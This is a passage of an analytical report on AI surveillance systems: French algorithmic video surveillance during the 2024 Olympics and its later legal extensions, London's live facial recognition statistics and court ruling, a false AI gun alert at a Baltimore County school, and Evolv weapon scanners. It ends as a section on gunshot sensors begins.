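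Moving the camera could also spoil the results. If a camera turns or zooms after calibration, the zone may cover the wrong part of the scene or disappear from view. SNCF therefore used no cameras with optical zoom. Most of the 997 cameras in Cannes can move, which is one reason the town analysed so few of them. Many of a city's existing cameras may be unsuitable for this software.

Abandoned-object detection confused bags with station furniture and with people sitting down. It also mistook homeless people for objects. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, cited this error in 2026, along with car headlights that had set off fire alerts. When the police tried to use the software to detect people who had fallen, it mistook any object of similar size for a person on the ground. They dropped the task before using it operationally.

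Mistaking a homeless person for luggage does more harm than mistaking a bench for luggage. Someone who sleeps in a station may trigger alerts night after night, each sending security staff to a person who has done nothing wrong. The software had no function for sorting people into categories, but its errors could still fall mostly on homeless people.

The companies had trained the software on short video clips beforehand, and its performance then stayed fixed. The law did not allow anyone to collect footage from the experiment to retrain it. A bench that set off false alerts in May could do so again in December unless someone redrew the zone or raised the threshold. Users relied heavily on high thresholds to limit alerts, at the risk of missing real events.

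### What the committee could not measure

Nobody knows how large the risk of missed events was, because users rarely had people check the video the software analyzed. Users told the committee they lacked the time and staff. The committee accepted this explanation for crowd movements but was less convinced by it for other tasks.

The 88% precision therefore does not show whether RATP's 305 correct density alerts covered nearly all the dangerous crowding in front of its cameras or only a tenth of it.

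The software can also miss an event because no camera covers it. After difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, during the Olympics, SNCF checked whether the software should have reported excessive crowding. It found that none of the cameras set up for that task could have captured any. The software had therefore made no detection error, but a station manager relying on it would have received no warning.

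The results also depend on figures that the users supplied themselves, using indicators that each organisation designed. Representatives of the police, SNCF and RATP also sat on the committee. Its independent members made many site visits and spoke to operators directly, which gives some protection against bias. All four users wanted the experiment to continue or become permanent, so they had little reason to overstate the number of useless alerts. The low figures for usefulness are therefore probably more trustworthy than the favourable opinions.

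### Civil liberties

The committee concluded that the experiment did not infringe civil liberties in its design or operation. It found that users had respected the main legal conditions, because the software was used only to look for the listed events, it identified nobody, and people made the decisions. The CNIL carried out six inspections during the Games and three afterwards. Its files were still open in early 2025, but it told the senators that the uses it had seen were legal.

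The one procedural failure the committee found was that the Paris police published the order authorising the software five days after they had started using it for the Olympics. The committee also considered the public insufficiently informed, so the fact that very few people contacted the software's users with questions or complaints is weak evidence that people were content. People who disliked the software could not opt out, because the decree removed the usual right to object to data processing.

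In a June 2024 opinion, the National Consultative Commission on Human Rights (CNCDH) doubted that the human operator would really make the decisions, warning that automation bias could lead the operator to carry out the software's suggestions instead of checking them. It asked the authorities to work out how to guarantee the operator's independence.

RATP's reviewers classed 516 of 2,085 alerts in the three tasks as false and found only 14 useful, so they were not simply accepting whatever the software flagged. But the CNCDH's warning could still apply if the alerts became more reliable, since people have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

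The Défenseure des droits, the independent official who handles complaints about rights and discrimination, shared the wider concern about privacy. In November 2024 she called for vigilance over public services' use of algorithms. The committee's finding does little to resolve this concern, because the committee judged a short experiment with strict limits. A system that was acceptable under those conditions could still become oppressive if it ran permanently in every city centre.

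La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, similarly objected that each small extension would make the next one easier and avoid a real public debate. The committee recorded the fear that this was a first step towards more intrusive systems, though whether it was depended on parliament's later decisions.

### The law since the Games

Parliament first tried to extend the experiment by adding a clause to a transport security bill. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council rejected the clause because it had no connection, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether a longer experiment would be acceptable.

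A law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps then extended the experiment to 31 December 2027, although that date falls before the Games. The law's rapporteur in the Assemblée nationale argued that the 2024 users had had too little time to choose and calibrate the software properly. Dumont and de La Gontrie had already found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and favoured an extension with better training, public information and evaluation.

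Article 50 of a broader security law known as RIPOST has since extended the experiment to 31 December 2030. The Assemblée nationale approved the final text on 21 July 2026. The article also allows the software to be used in and around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to safety, even when no event is taking place. The interior minister decides which places qualify.

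The length of each authorisation now depends on the kind of place:

| Place | Maximum authorisation |
|---|---|
| Events and the transport serving them | One month, renewable |
| Places at risk because of exceptional circumstances | Three months, renewable |
| Places permanently at risk | As long as the permit for the site's cameras |

For a place permanently at risk, this comes close to making the software a normal part of the camera system until the end of 2030. Authorisations must still end if their conditions no longer hold, but a permanent risk is unlikely to go away. The article also allows analysis of drone footage, as the 2023 law did, and leaves the ban on facial recognition unchanged.

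The Constitutional Council upheld most of RIPOST on 14 August 2026 but struck down several parts, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). One of these parts concerned pseudonyms for police officers, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026). Article 50 was not struck down and is now law, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). In September 2026, the group noted that the list of places was still unknown and asked whether the evaluation committee would continue.

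La Quadrature du Net correctly predicted that the experiment would grow, but its most serious worry, a move to facial recognition, has not come true under this law. The 2024 evidence gave parliament a reason to test the software further, particularly at ordinary events and quiet sites, but much less reason to allow near-permanent use, because nobody had established how many real events the software missed.

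Outside the experiment, French law still strictly limits algorithmic video surveillance. In January 2026, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the city of Nice could not use algorithms to analyse images from cameras at school entrances. The law permits cameras in public places, but that permission does not extend to software that automatically analyses all their footage.

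Veesion, a French company, sells shops software that looks for suspicious gestures by shoppers. The CNIL found that the software did not comply with data protection law, and in June 2024 a Conseil d'État judge refused the company's urgent request to suspend that decision. La Quadrature du Net reports that many shops continue to install such software.

The Assemblée nationale has passed a bill that would legalise algorithmic video surveillance, as a separate experiment and solely to prevent theft, in shops and shopping centres particularly exposed to theft or assault. The version sent to the Sénat requires shops to inform the public beforehand. Theft was not among the eight types of event covered by the Olympic experiment, so its results are little help in predicting how well this would work. The bill has stalled, and an attempt to add its contents to RIPOST failed when a joint committee of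 the two houses removed them. Even if the bill passes, the shop experiment would end on 31 December 2027.

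## Live facial recognition by police in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, has used live facial recognition in regular operations since January 2020. The technology compares the faces of passers-by in real time with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. Officers could only do this badly on their own, since nobody can remember 15,000 faces while watching a crowd walk past, but they still decide whether to stop anyone.

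### From watchlist to arrest

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) ruled on the Metropolitan Police's policy for live facial recognition and set out the procedure in detail. An officer first applies in writing to use the cameras at a particular place and time. The policy allows this at crime or missing-person hotspots, at places where intelligence suggests a particular person will be, or to protect certain events and critical infrastructure. An authorising officer must refuse if the operation would be disproportionate.

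Staff then build the watchlist, which can include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people under court orders and missing people. Between September 2024 and May 2025 the lists averaged 15,537 people.

The cameras usually sit on a van. When someone walks past, the software finds their face, converts its features into a set of numbers called a template, and compares this with the template of every photograph on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If no score passes the threshold, which has been 0.64 since July 2024, the software immediately deletes the person's template and blurs their face on the officers' screen.

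If a score passes the threshold, the software raises an alert and a trained officer compares the two images. Under the policy, officers cannot arrest, search or detain anyone based on an alert alone, but they will generally speak to the person. They may ask for identification and check police records before arresting the person or letting them go. The force deletes the watchlist within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, the video within 31 days.

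### Ten errors and two percentages

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the force carried out 203 deployments and scanned 3,147,436 faces. The software raised 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false, and officers arrested 962 people, according to the force's annual report and Jacques's (2025) summary, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is 10 false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. This is in effect the false positive rate, so a commuter's chance of being flagged by mistake was one in 315,000. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the chance that the software has picked the wrong person. That is the same 10 false alerts divided by the total number of alerts, or 0.48%, so precision was about 99.5%.

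A smaller share of the alerts would have been correct if fewer of the people scanned had been wanted. If wanted people had been a hundred times rarer, the software would have raised about 21 correct alerts and the same 10 false ones. About a third of its alerts would have been wrong, but the force could still have reported a false alert rate of 0.0003%.

Fewer than half of the alerts led to an arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is partly because the watchlists include people under court orders, whom officers stop to check their compliance. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. The other 27 stops count as successes for the software, but the usefulness of those alerts depends on how valuable such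 checks are.

Officers caught only some of the software's errors when they compared the faces themselves. They did not stop four of the 10 people wrongly flagged. They spoke to the other six, each for less than five minutes according to the force, and arrested none of them. The comparison is difficult because the software only sends officers pairs of faces that look very alike. Officers may also use a short conversation to check a doubtful match, so the six stops were not necessarily errors of judgement.

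### What a stricter threshold costs

From January to early September 2024, there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. The force raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 and then 0.64 that July. Over the following year, the false positive rate was about nine times lower.

The same figures imply that correct alerts also became rarer, falling from about one in 720 faces to one in 1,520. The stricter threshold may have caused the software to miss more wanted people. But the force also introduced a new policy in September 2024, which may have changed the sites and watchlists, and the stricter threshold was already in use for the last weeks of the earlier period. The force's published totals don't include wanted people who walked past without an alert, so they can't show whether the software missed more of them.

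Longer watchlists also produce more errors, because each extra photograph gives the software another chance to make a false match. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the force's software on footage from real deployments, at a threshold of 0.60. It wrongly flagged about one person in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. Write *N* for the number of people on the list and *m* for the chance that a single comparison produces a false match. When *m* is tiny:

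**chance of a false alert ≈ N × m**

Based on the laboratory's results, *m* is about one in 60 million. With the average London watchlist, that would mean roughly 800 false alerts in the year instead of 10. The higher threshold probably explains part of the gap, but even in early 2024, when the force mostly used a threshold of 0.60, it recorded far fewer errors than this calculation predicts. The test may have been harder than ordinary use, or the force may count errors differently.

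The low false-alert rate applies to a particular product, threshold and watchlist length. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes the same laboratory's test of a rival product, with watchlists of up to 180,000 people. With a list of 180,000, the London software would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 330, given the false-match rate per watchlist entry (*m*) measured for it.

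### Who the false alerts concern

Eight of the 10 false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant.

Ten cases can still reveal a large imbalance. If errors affected passers-by at random, the chance that eight or more of the ten would involve Black people would depend on the make-up of the crowd. If 40% of the people scanned were Black, the chance would be about 1.2%. It would pass 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only if about half were Black.

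The force's reply seems doubtful as it stands. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, found that more than half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with above-average Black populations. But the highest proportion of Black residents cited in the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) is 40%, in Thornton Heath. Passers-by may differ from residents, and the force may have used another test.

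The sample is too small to identify the cause. The software may be worse at telling Black faces apart, or the watchlists may contain many Black people, which would give Black passers-by more potential lookalikes even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. A better algorithm might fix the first problem, but the second would require changing the lists or locations.

The force told the High Court that the National Physical Laboratory had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender, and the claimants did not dispute this. The finding is evidence against a large bias in the software. But false matches are rare at these thresholds, so a test may miss a moderate difference. Nor can a test show who will be on the watchlist or where the police will park the van.

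### The railway pilot

British Transport Police, which covers the railways, began a six-month pilot at major London stations in February 2026. By late June, the pilot had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The table compares this with the Metropolitan Police's results, including those from its pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London.

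| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 10 | 962 arrests |
| Croydon, fixed cameras | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 arrests |
| British Transport Police | over 330,000 | 1 | No correct alerts |

The false positive rate at the stations was almost the same as the Metropolitan Police's, about one in 330,000. The software found nobody on the watchlist, so its precision there was zero. Had the stations matched the Metropolitan Police's rate of correct alerts, they would have produced about 217, so chance cannot explain the difference.

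The base rate here is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, which depends on both the crowd and the list. British Transport Police describes the railway population as transient, and people on its list may not have used those stations while the cameras were on. Its list may also have been shorter, but a list a tenth as long would still have produced about 20 correct alerts if the people on it had been equally likely to pass. Length alone is therefore an unlikely explanation unless the list was very short.

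Wanted people could also have avoided the cameras, since the force announced each deployment in advance and offered alternative routes through the station. Or they may have walked past the cameras undetected. Officers could test this by adding their own photographs to the watchlist and walking past.

### Croydon's fixed cameras

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at two points on Croydon's high street. Officers monitored the feeds remotely and switched the cameras on only when colleagues were on the ground. The force reported 173 arrests in 24 operations in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, and offences against women and girls were 21% lower.

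The announcement mentions no control area, so crime may have fallen just as much in similar town centres without the cameras. The force chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, so some of the fall could be a return to more usual levels. It had also used facial recognition there before, so the year used for comparison may have included the technology too.

One arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for about 101 hours, just over 2% of the six months. They could have reduced crime at other times by removing prolific offenders or making people expect to be caught. But neighbourhood police teams also took part in every operation and could have had some of the same effects. The fall in crime is therefore weak evidence that the cameras prevented offences, although the arrests are good evidence that they found wanted people.

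### The judicial review

On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works to protect young people from violence, with a man on the watchlist. The man was Thompson's brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right person but still questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They ended the stop after checking police records on his brother, and Thompson proved his identity with a picture of his passport on his phone. The force says no false alert has ever led to an arrest, which can be true even when misidentified people are questioned and threatened with arrest.

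Thompson sued together with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The force replaced its policy in September 2024 and agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, so the court did not rule on his stop. The claimants challenged the new policy instead.

The claimants argued that the London police policy left officers too free to choose where to use live facial recognition. They did not argue that the technology was always unlawful. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, rules that allow interference with private life must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's rules failed this test because they did not adequately limit who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go.

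London's policy defines a crime hotspot as an area 300 to 500 metres across that is in the top quarter of its local police district for crime or for growth in crime. The claimants' expert estimated that hotspots and their access routes covered 85% of the force's territory, or 62% when he counted only roads and paths. The force calculated that the parts of hotspots where it could physically deploy cameras covered 7.6%.

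Holgate and Farbey ruled for the force on 21 April 2026. They found the dispute over percentages irrelevant, because a policy can cover most of a city and still constrain officers with clear rules. In their view, the rules on purpose, people and places worked together, and the duty to refuse disproportionate deployments added another limit. They accepted that some people on a list, such as those wanted by the courts, need not be connected to the place where the police use the list.

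The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the use of facial recognition was proportionate, and the judges called their submissions on discrimination thin. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The judges expressly left the merits of the technology to others, so the force's head, Mark Rowley, went further than the ruling when he said that the question was no longer whether to use it.

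The ruling came from the Divisional Court, which is below the Court of Appeal. That court had also found the rules clear enough in the South Wales case, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

### The dispute over scale

Supporters can point to arrests of people whom ordinary policing had failed to find for years. One man arrested at the 2025 carnival had been wanted since 2015, and a woman arrested in Croydon had been at large for more than 20 years. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, with more than 1,400 people charged or cautioned. Almost everyone else passes without being stopped, and the software deletes their biometric templates immediately. In a survey for the mayor's office, about 80% of Londoners supported the technology, and 85% supported it for purposes such as finding serious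 and violent criminals.

Critics reply that the police scanned about 3,270 faces for each arrest, nearly all of them of people under no suspicion. They also fear that facial recognition will deter people from protesting, and Carlo herself stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because of the cameras.

Much of the disagreement is about whether millions of very small intrusions add up to a large one. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that they do not, because the effect on each passer-by was negligible and the number of people affected did not make it greater. Under the Metropolitan Police's own policy, however, a deployment is harder to justify when it affects more people's rights. The court's reasoning is persuasive for one person whose biometric template is deleted, but less so for a city where people expect the police to check their identity wherever they go, since that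 expectation changes public life in a way that no single scan does.

Police would probably have caught some of the 962 people without facial recognition, and officers could have spent the time on other work. Garbett has called on the force to publish the full financial and operational costs. Without those figures, nobody can say whether facial recognition finds wanted people more cheaply than conventional policing.

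### The planned law

No Act of Parliament specifically governs police facial recognition. Forces rely on their common-law powers to prevent and detect crime, within limits set by data protection, equality and human rights law. In August 2026 the privacy regulator urged forces using the technology to follow its recommendations on data governance (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

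After a public consultation, the government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate on facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent testing for bias, a code of practice for police and another for businesses, including shops. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology, but only in extreme cases. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government plans to legislate through the Police Reform Bill, and that the existing surveillance camera commissioner supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards.

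The government is already paying to triple the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales. Its proposed law would allow police to use them only where officers believe that wanted people "could be present". How much this restricts the police will depend on the final wording. This test would probably have permitted the railway pilot, which found no wanted people, because officers could reasonably have believed that some might pass through Euston station.

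## AI gun detection and the handcuffed student in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a 16-year-old and handcuffed him after software mistook his bag of crisps for a firearm. Three reviewers had spotted the mistake and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

### How an alert reaches a school

The software, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, searches images from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. When an object scores above a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff check the image and forward it to the school district if they think the threat may be real (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The district's safety staff then check it again and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Nobody is supposed to take further action after an alert is cancelled.

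Baltimore County's public schools introduced the system in 2023 and had installed it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. The district pays $2.6 million over three years, according to The Baltimore Banner. The district allocates $560,000 a year to Omnilert's monitoring service, in which people check what the software flags. If that comes out of the same contract, it makes up almost two thirds of the total.

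Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). They have no role in the review. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner.

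### From the alert to the handcuffs

Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating Doritos and waiting for a lift home. The district's timeline of what followed is short:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
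| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen said that officers pointed their guns at him, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him, bent him over the bonnet of a police car and searched him. His grandfather, Lamont Davis, said there were eight guns. The officers found the crisp bag. According to a lawsuit that Allen and three friends have since filed, officers handcuffed and searched all four of them, although the software had flagged only what Allen was holding.

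Two groups had checked the alert by 7:06. Omnilert's staff wrongly judged it valid, but the district's reviewers correctly cancelled it within two minutes, so automation bias among the reviewers was not the problem. The principal, who was outside the review, could still start a police response, and nobody who handled her report found out that the reviewers had cancelled the alert.

The report also seems to have lost information each time it was passed on. The principal had a picture that software had flagged. By the time the first officer arrived, the report described a suspicious person with a weapon. If that was all the officers knew, they could not have known that software had raised the alarm, or that someone working with their department had helped to cancel it. The police said their officers acted appropriately on the information they had. That may be true, but the information was 17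 minutes out of date.

The principal would have lost almost nothing by waiting for the reviewers, who needed two minutes. The police she called arrived 19 minutes after the alert, probably too late to stop someone who really was about to shoot.

It would be unfair to put all the blame on the principal. The district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer, and only later said that administrators should work directly with central security staff. If the spokesperson could misstate the rule under ordinary conditions, a principal could easily get it wrong while looking at what appeared to be an armed student.

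### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigates complaints about the state's schools, reported on the incident in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of the office's findings. The alert went to five people in the school system and ten in the police department.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation arrived as another text message, which investigators said a user could overlook while zooming in on a phone. She told investigators she had also tried to contact safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

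The cancellation therefore reached her phone, but she did not see it in time. This is a predictable weakness in the design, because the alert led to a video of a student who seemed to be holding a gun, and a frightened person is likely to keep looking at that video rather than notice a cancellation sent as a line of text.

The district said it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but investigators could not verify this because it supplied no attendance logs. They found that it had held only a few meetings about the alerts and provided no individual training. They recommended three changes:

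- The district's safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- Executive staff and the police should have training twice a year.

The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained all administrators and its police partners. The first two changes seem more promising than the third, because they would still help someone who forgets the procedure under stress.

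The inspector general also published figures on the whole system's performance. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If the two figures cover comparable periods, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reach the district, and fewer than four require a call to the police.

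The students' lawsuit describes this as a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that the claim is too strong, because some of the alerts concerned replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. The term is also wrong, since a false positive rate is the share of harmless scenes that are flagged, and the software must be flagging only a tiny fraction of those that thousands of cameras record. The inspector general's figure is closer to the share of alerts that were useful, although staff can also act usefully on an alert without the police. Stoddard, for example, contacts parents when their children have been playing with toy weapons.

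The district received thousands of alerts over the two years. Assuming a total of 2,000 to 10,000, its central reviewers handled about three to 14 a day, few enough to examine each one properly. The officer on duty at Cannes, by comparison, received two a minute. The average school would have had only 12 to 60 alerts over the two years. A principal who sees so few has little chance to learn that almost all of them involve no real threat, so each one may be more alarming.

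### Whether the system "worked as intended"

After the incident, both Omnilert and the district said the technology had worked as intended. Omnilert also called the alert a "false positive", according to The Baltimore Sun (2025). The two statements are compatible because Omnilert designed its software to flag anything that looks enough like a gun and leave the decision to people. A false alert followed by a human check is therefore normal operation.

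But by that standard, almost no false alert could count as a failure. The claim also leaves out Omnilert's own staff, who are part of the service it sells and were supposed to filter out this kind of mistake. According to the company's spokesperson, they instead "verified and forwarded" the image because it closely resembled someone holding a gun.

Omnilert defended the mistake as reasonable. Its spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that the image still looks like a gun to most people who know it isn't one. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert has declined to release it, citing its privacy policy, so the public cannot judge who is right. The inspector general thought that the position and angle of Allen's hand had triggered the alert more than the bag itself.

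According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. If that were a true probability, nine in ten alerts with that score would involve a gun. Since fewer than 1% of the forwarded alerts required a call to the police, either nearly all the others had much lower scores or the score measures how closely an object resembles a gun. The second explanation seems more likely, because a score based only on the picture doesn't reflect how rare guns are outside a school after football practice. A reviewer who reads such a score as the chance that a student is armed will greatly overestimate the danger.

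The notifications were part of the system too, so if a principal can miss a cancellation because she is zooming in on the picture, the design is flawed even if the system worked as designed.

### Race

Allen and his three friends are Black. Davis suspected that racial bias played a part, and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. AFRO reports that civil rights groups, including the Randallstown branch of the NAACP, blamed systemic bias and called for audits of the technology. The inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted students of colour, but concluded that the software "did not show any bias" because it analyses moving objects and does not take race or gender into account.

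That conclusion is about what the software takes into account. Software that ignores race can still produce unequal outcomes, because the number of students whom police wrongly stop depends on more than the software:

**wrongful stops = hours on camera × false alerts per hour × share of false alerts that reach the police**

Suppose the software is equally accurate for two groups of students, but one group stays for evening practice and spends twice as long in front of the cameras. If staff are also one and a half times as likely to call the police about that group, it will have three times as many wrongful stops. The inspector general's reasoning applies only to the software's accuracy, while staff decide whether to call the police and can see exactly who is in the picture.

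Even the middle term could differ between groups. The software analyses images of objects in people's hands, and skin tone affects the contrast between hand and object, especially in poor light. The Kenwood alert came after sunset, and Omnilert mentioned the lighting. These facts suggest how a difference could arise but don't show that one exists.

Staged tests could settle that question if people with different skin tones held the same objects in the same light. For the last term, the district could compare how often alerts about Black and white students led to a police call, including calls made outside the official procedure. A single incident can't answer either question. The missed cancellation is enough to explain the principal's call, but race may still have influenced how threatening the picture looked to her.

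The chilling effect on Allen himself is clearer. A month later he was in therapy and avoiding the benches where he had been sitting, according to his grandfather. Allen had earlier said he would wait indoors after practice.

### The gun at Antioch High School

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, a 17-year-old opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, injured another student and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert software failed to detect his gun, according to Techdirt's *Student Gets Handcuffed, Searched At Gunpoint* (2025).

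In May 2026 an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The student alleges that the software was running but did not identify the handgun before the first shots, and that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

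Camera software can't find a gun in a bag or under a coat. It can give a warning only once someone takes the gun out in view of a camera, which an attacker may do seconds before firing. If the Antioch gun was in clear view and the software failed to recognise it, better software could fix the problem. If no camera had a usable picture of the gun, the fix would be more cameras or a different kind of detector.

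One missed gun is little evidence of how often the software misses guns in general. Other experience with detecting weapons from cameras does not offer much reassurance either, since the tests at Cannes gave uneven results.

The district could have prevented the armed response to the false alert at Kenwood by making sure that anyone who had seen the alert also saw the cancellation. This would not have caused the software to miss any more guns, because the alert threshold would have stayed the same. A stricter threshold might also have spared Allen, but it would make another missed gun, like the one at Antioch, more likely.

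### Evolv's scanners

Evolv, another American company, sells walk-through scanners for entrances. The scanners use sensors and AI to tell weapons from everyday metal objects, so unlike camera software, they can detect concealed guns. Baltimore City's schools have a $5.5 million contract for them, according to Parker and Pryce.

New York's police tried the scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. According to the department's own figures, they scanned 2,749 people, found 12 knives and no guns, and had 118 false alerts. This means 4.3% of scans produced a false alert, and about 9% of alerts turned up a knife. The share of useful alerts may have been lower, because the police did not say how many of the knives were illegal to carry. At an entrance that 1,000 people use every hour, the same false alert rate would mean 43 needless searches an hour.

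The trial cannot show whether the scanners missed any guns, because the police did not search everyone who passed through without an alert. Techdirt attributes the scanners' poor performance in the subway to the electrical equipment and the constant movement of people.

Schools have had trouble with missed knives. Education Week (2023) describes a district where a high school student stabbed a classmate with a knife that the scanners had apparently missed. The district kept the scanners in its elementary and middle schools but replaced them at the high school with conventional metal detectors and bag scanners. These are slower, but the acting superintendent said high school students mainly chose knives as weapons. Staff can make the replaced type of scanner more sensitive to small knives, but this usually causes more false alerts.

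In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of deceiving customers with claims that its scanners could detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. Under the settlement, Evolv may not make unsupported claims about its products' accuracy, and it had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv said the case concerned its past marketing and not how well its scanners work, but that distinction does little to help a school that relied on the marketing when choosing a scanner.

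A false alert from a scanner usually leads to a bag search by someone nearby, so a school might accept a 4% false positive rate at its front door, while a far lower rate is still dangerous in a system that can bring armed police. The searches need staff, though, and the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) puts the minimum at two people per lane and names staffing as the main barrier for most school systems. It also reports that each AI scanner costs $100,000 on average, while camera software costs about $3,000 per school to install, plus $100 to $300 per camera each year. The price difference helps explain why six of Maryland's 24 school systems were considering camera software in 2025, in addition to the four that already used it, while none was considering AI scanners.

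### What Maryland requires, and the students' lawsuit

A Maryland law passed in 2025, before the Kenwood incident, required the Center to conduct this study of the best ways to detect weapons in schools and rapidly report them to the police. The final report, due on 1 December 2026, was to assess the technologies' effectiveness, bias and privacy. The law sets no rules for how schools must handle an alert.

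In its interim report, the Center states that every alert needs human verification because no system is completely accurate. Kenwood shows that verification isn't enough, since people verified that alert twice and the second group reached the right answer, yet a student was still handcuffed. Faster reporting to the police, one of the study's aims, would also have made matters worse that evening.

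On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after police handcuffed Allen, Omnilert's system raised another false alarm in the county, reporting a possible gun at Parkville High School. Staff relocated students and police found no threat, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Allen and his friends sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The students accuse the police of unlawful stops and searches, and Omnilert of negligence. They also say that officials had "no standards or protocols" to protect against false alerts, according to *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026). This last claim seems overstated, since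 the district had a procedure and its reviewers followed it. The stronger complaint is that the procedure did not stop someone from passing on a cancelled alert.

Eberhart (2026) points out in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* that the case will show whether a vendor has to answer in court for its software's mistakes. Omnilert can argue that the district caught the error within two minutes and that the harm came from what the principal did afterwards. The students can reply that Omnilert's staff should never have forwarded the image and that its notifications made the cancellation easy to miss. Both arguments have some force, and a court could find more than one defendant responsible.

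Besides damages, the students want a court order barring the county and its schools from using this or similar software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Two days after the students sued, the district still stood by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

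## Gunshot sensors and drones that respond to alarms

Between January 2020 and May 2021, Chicago police responded to 50,176 alerts from ShotSpotter, a system of microphones meant to detect gunfire, and recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them. ShotSpotter, made by the American company SoundThinking, is the most widely used gunshot detection system.

### From a bang to a patrol car

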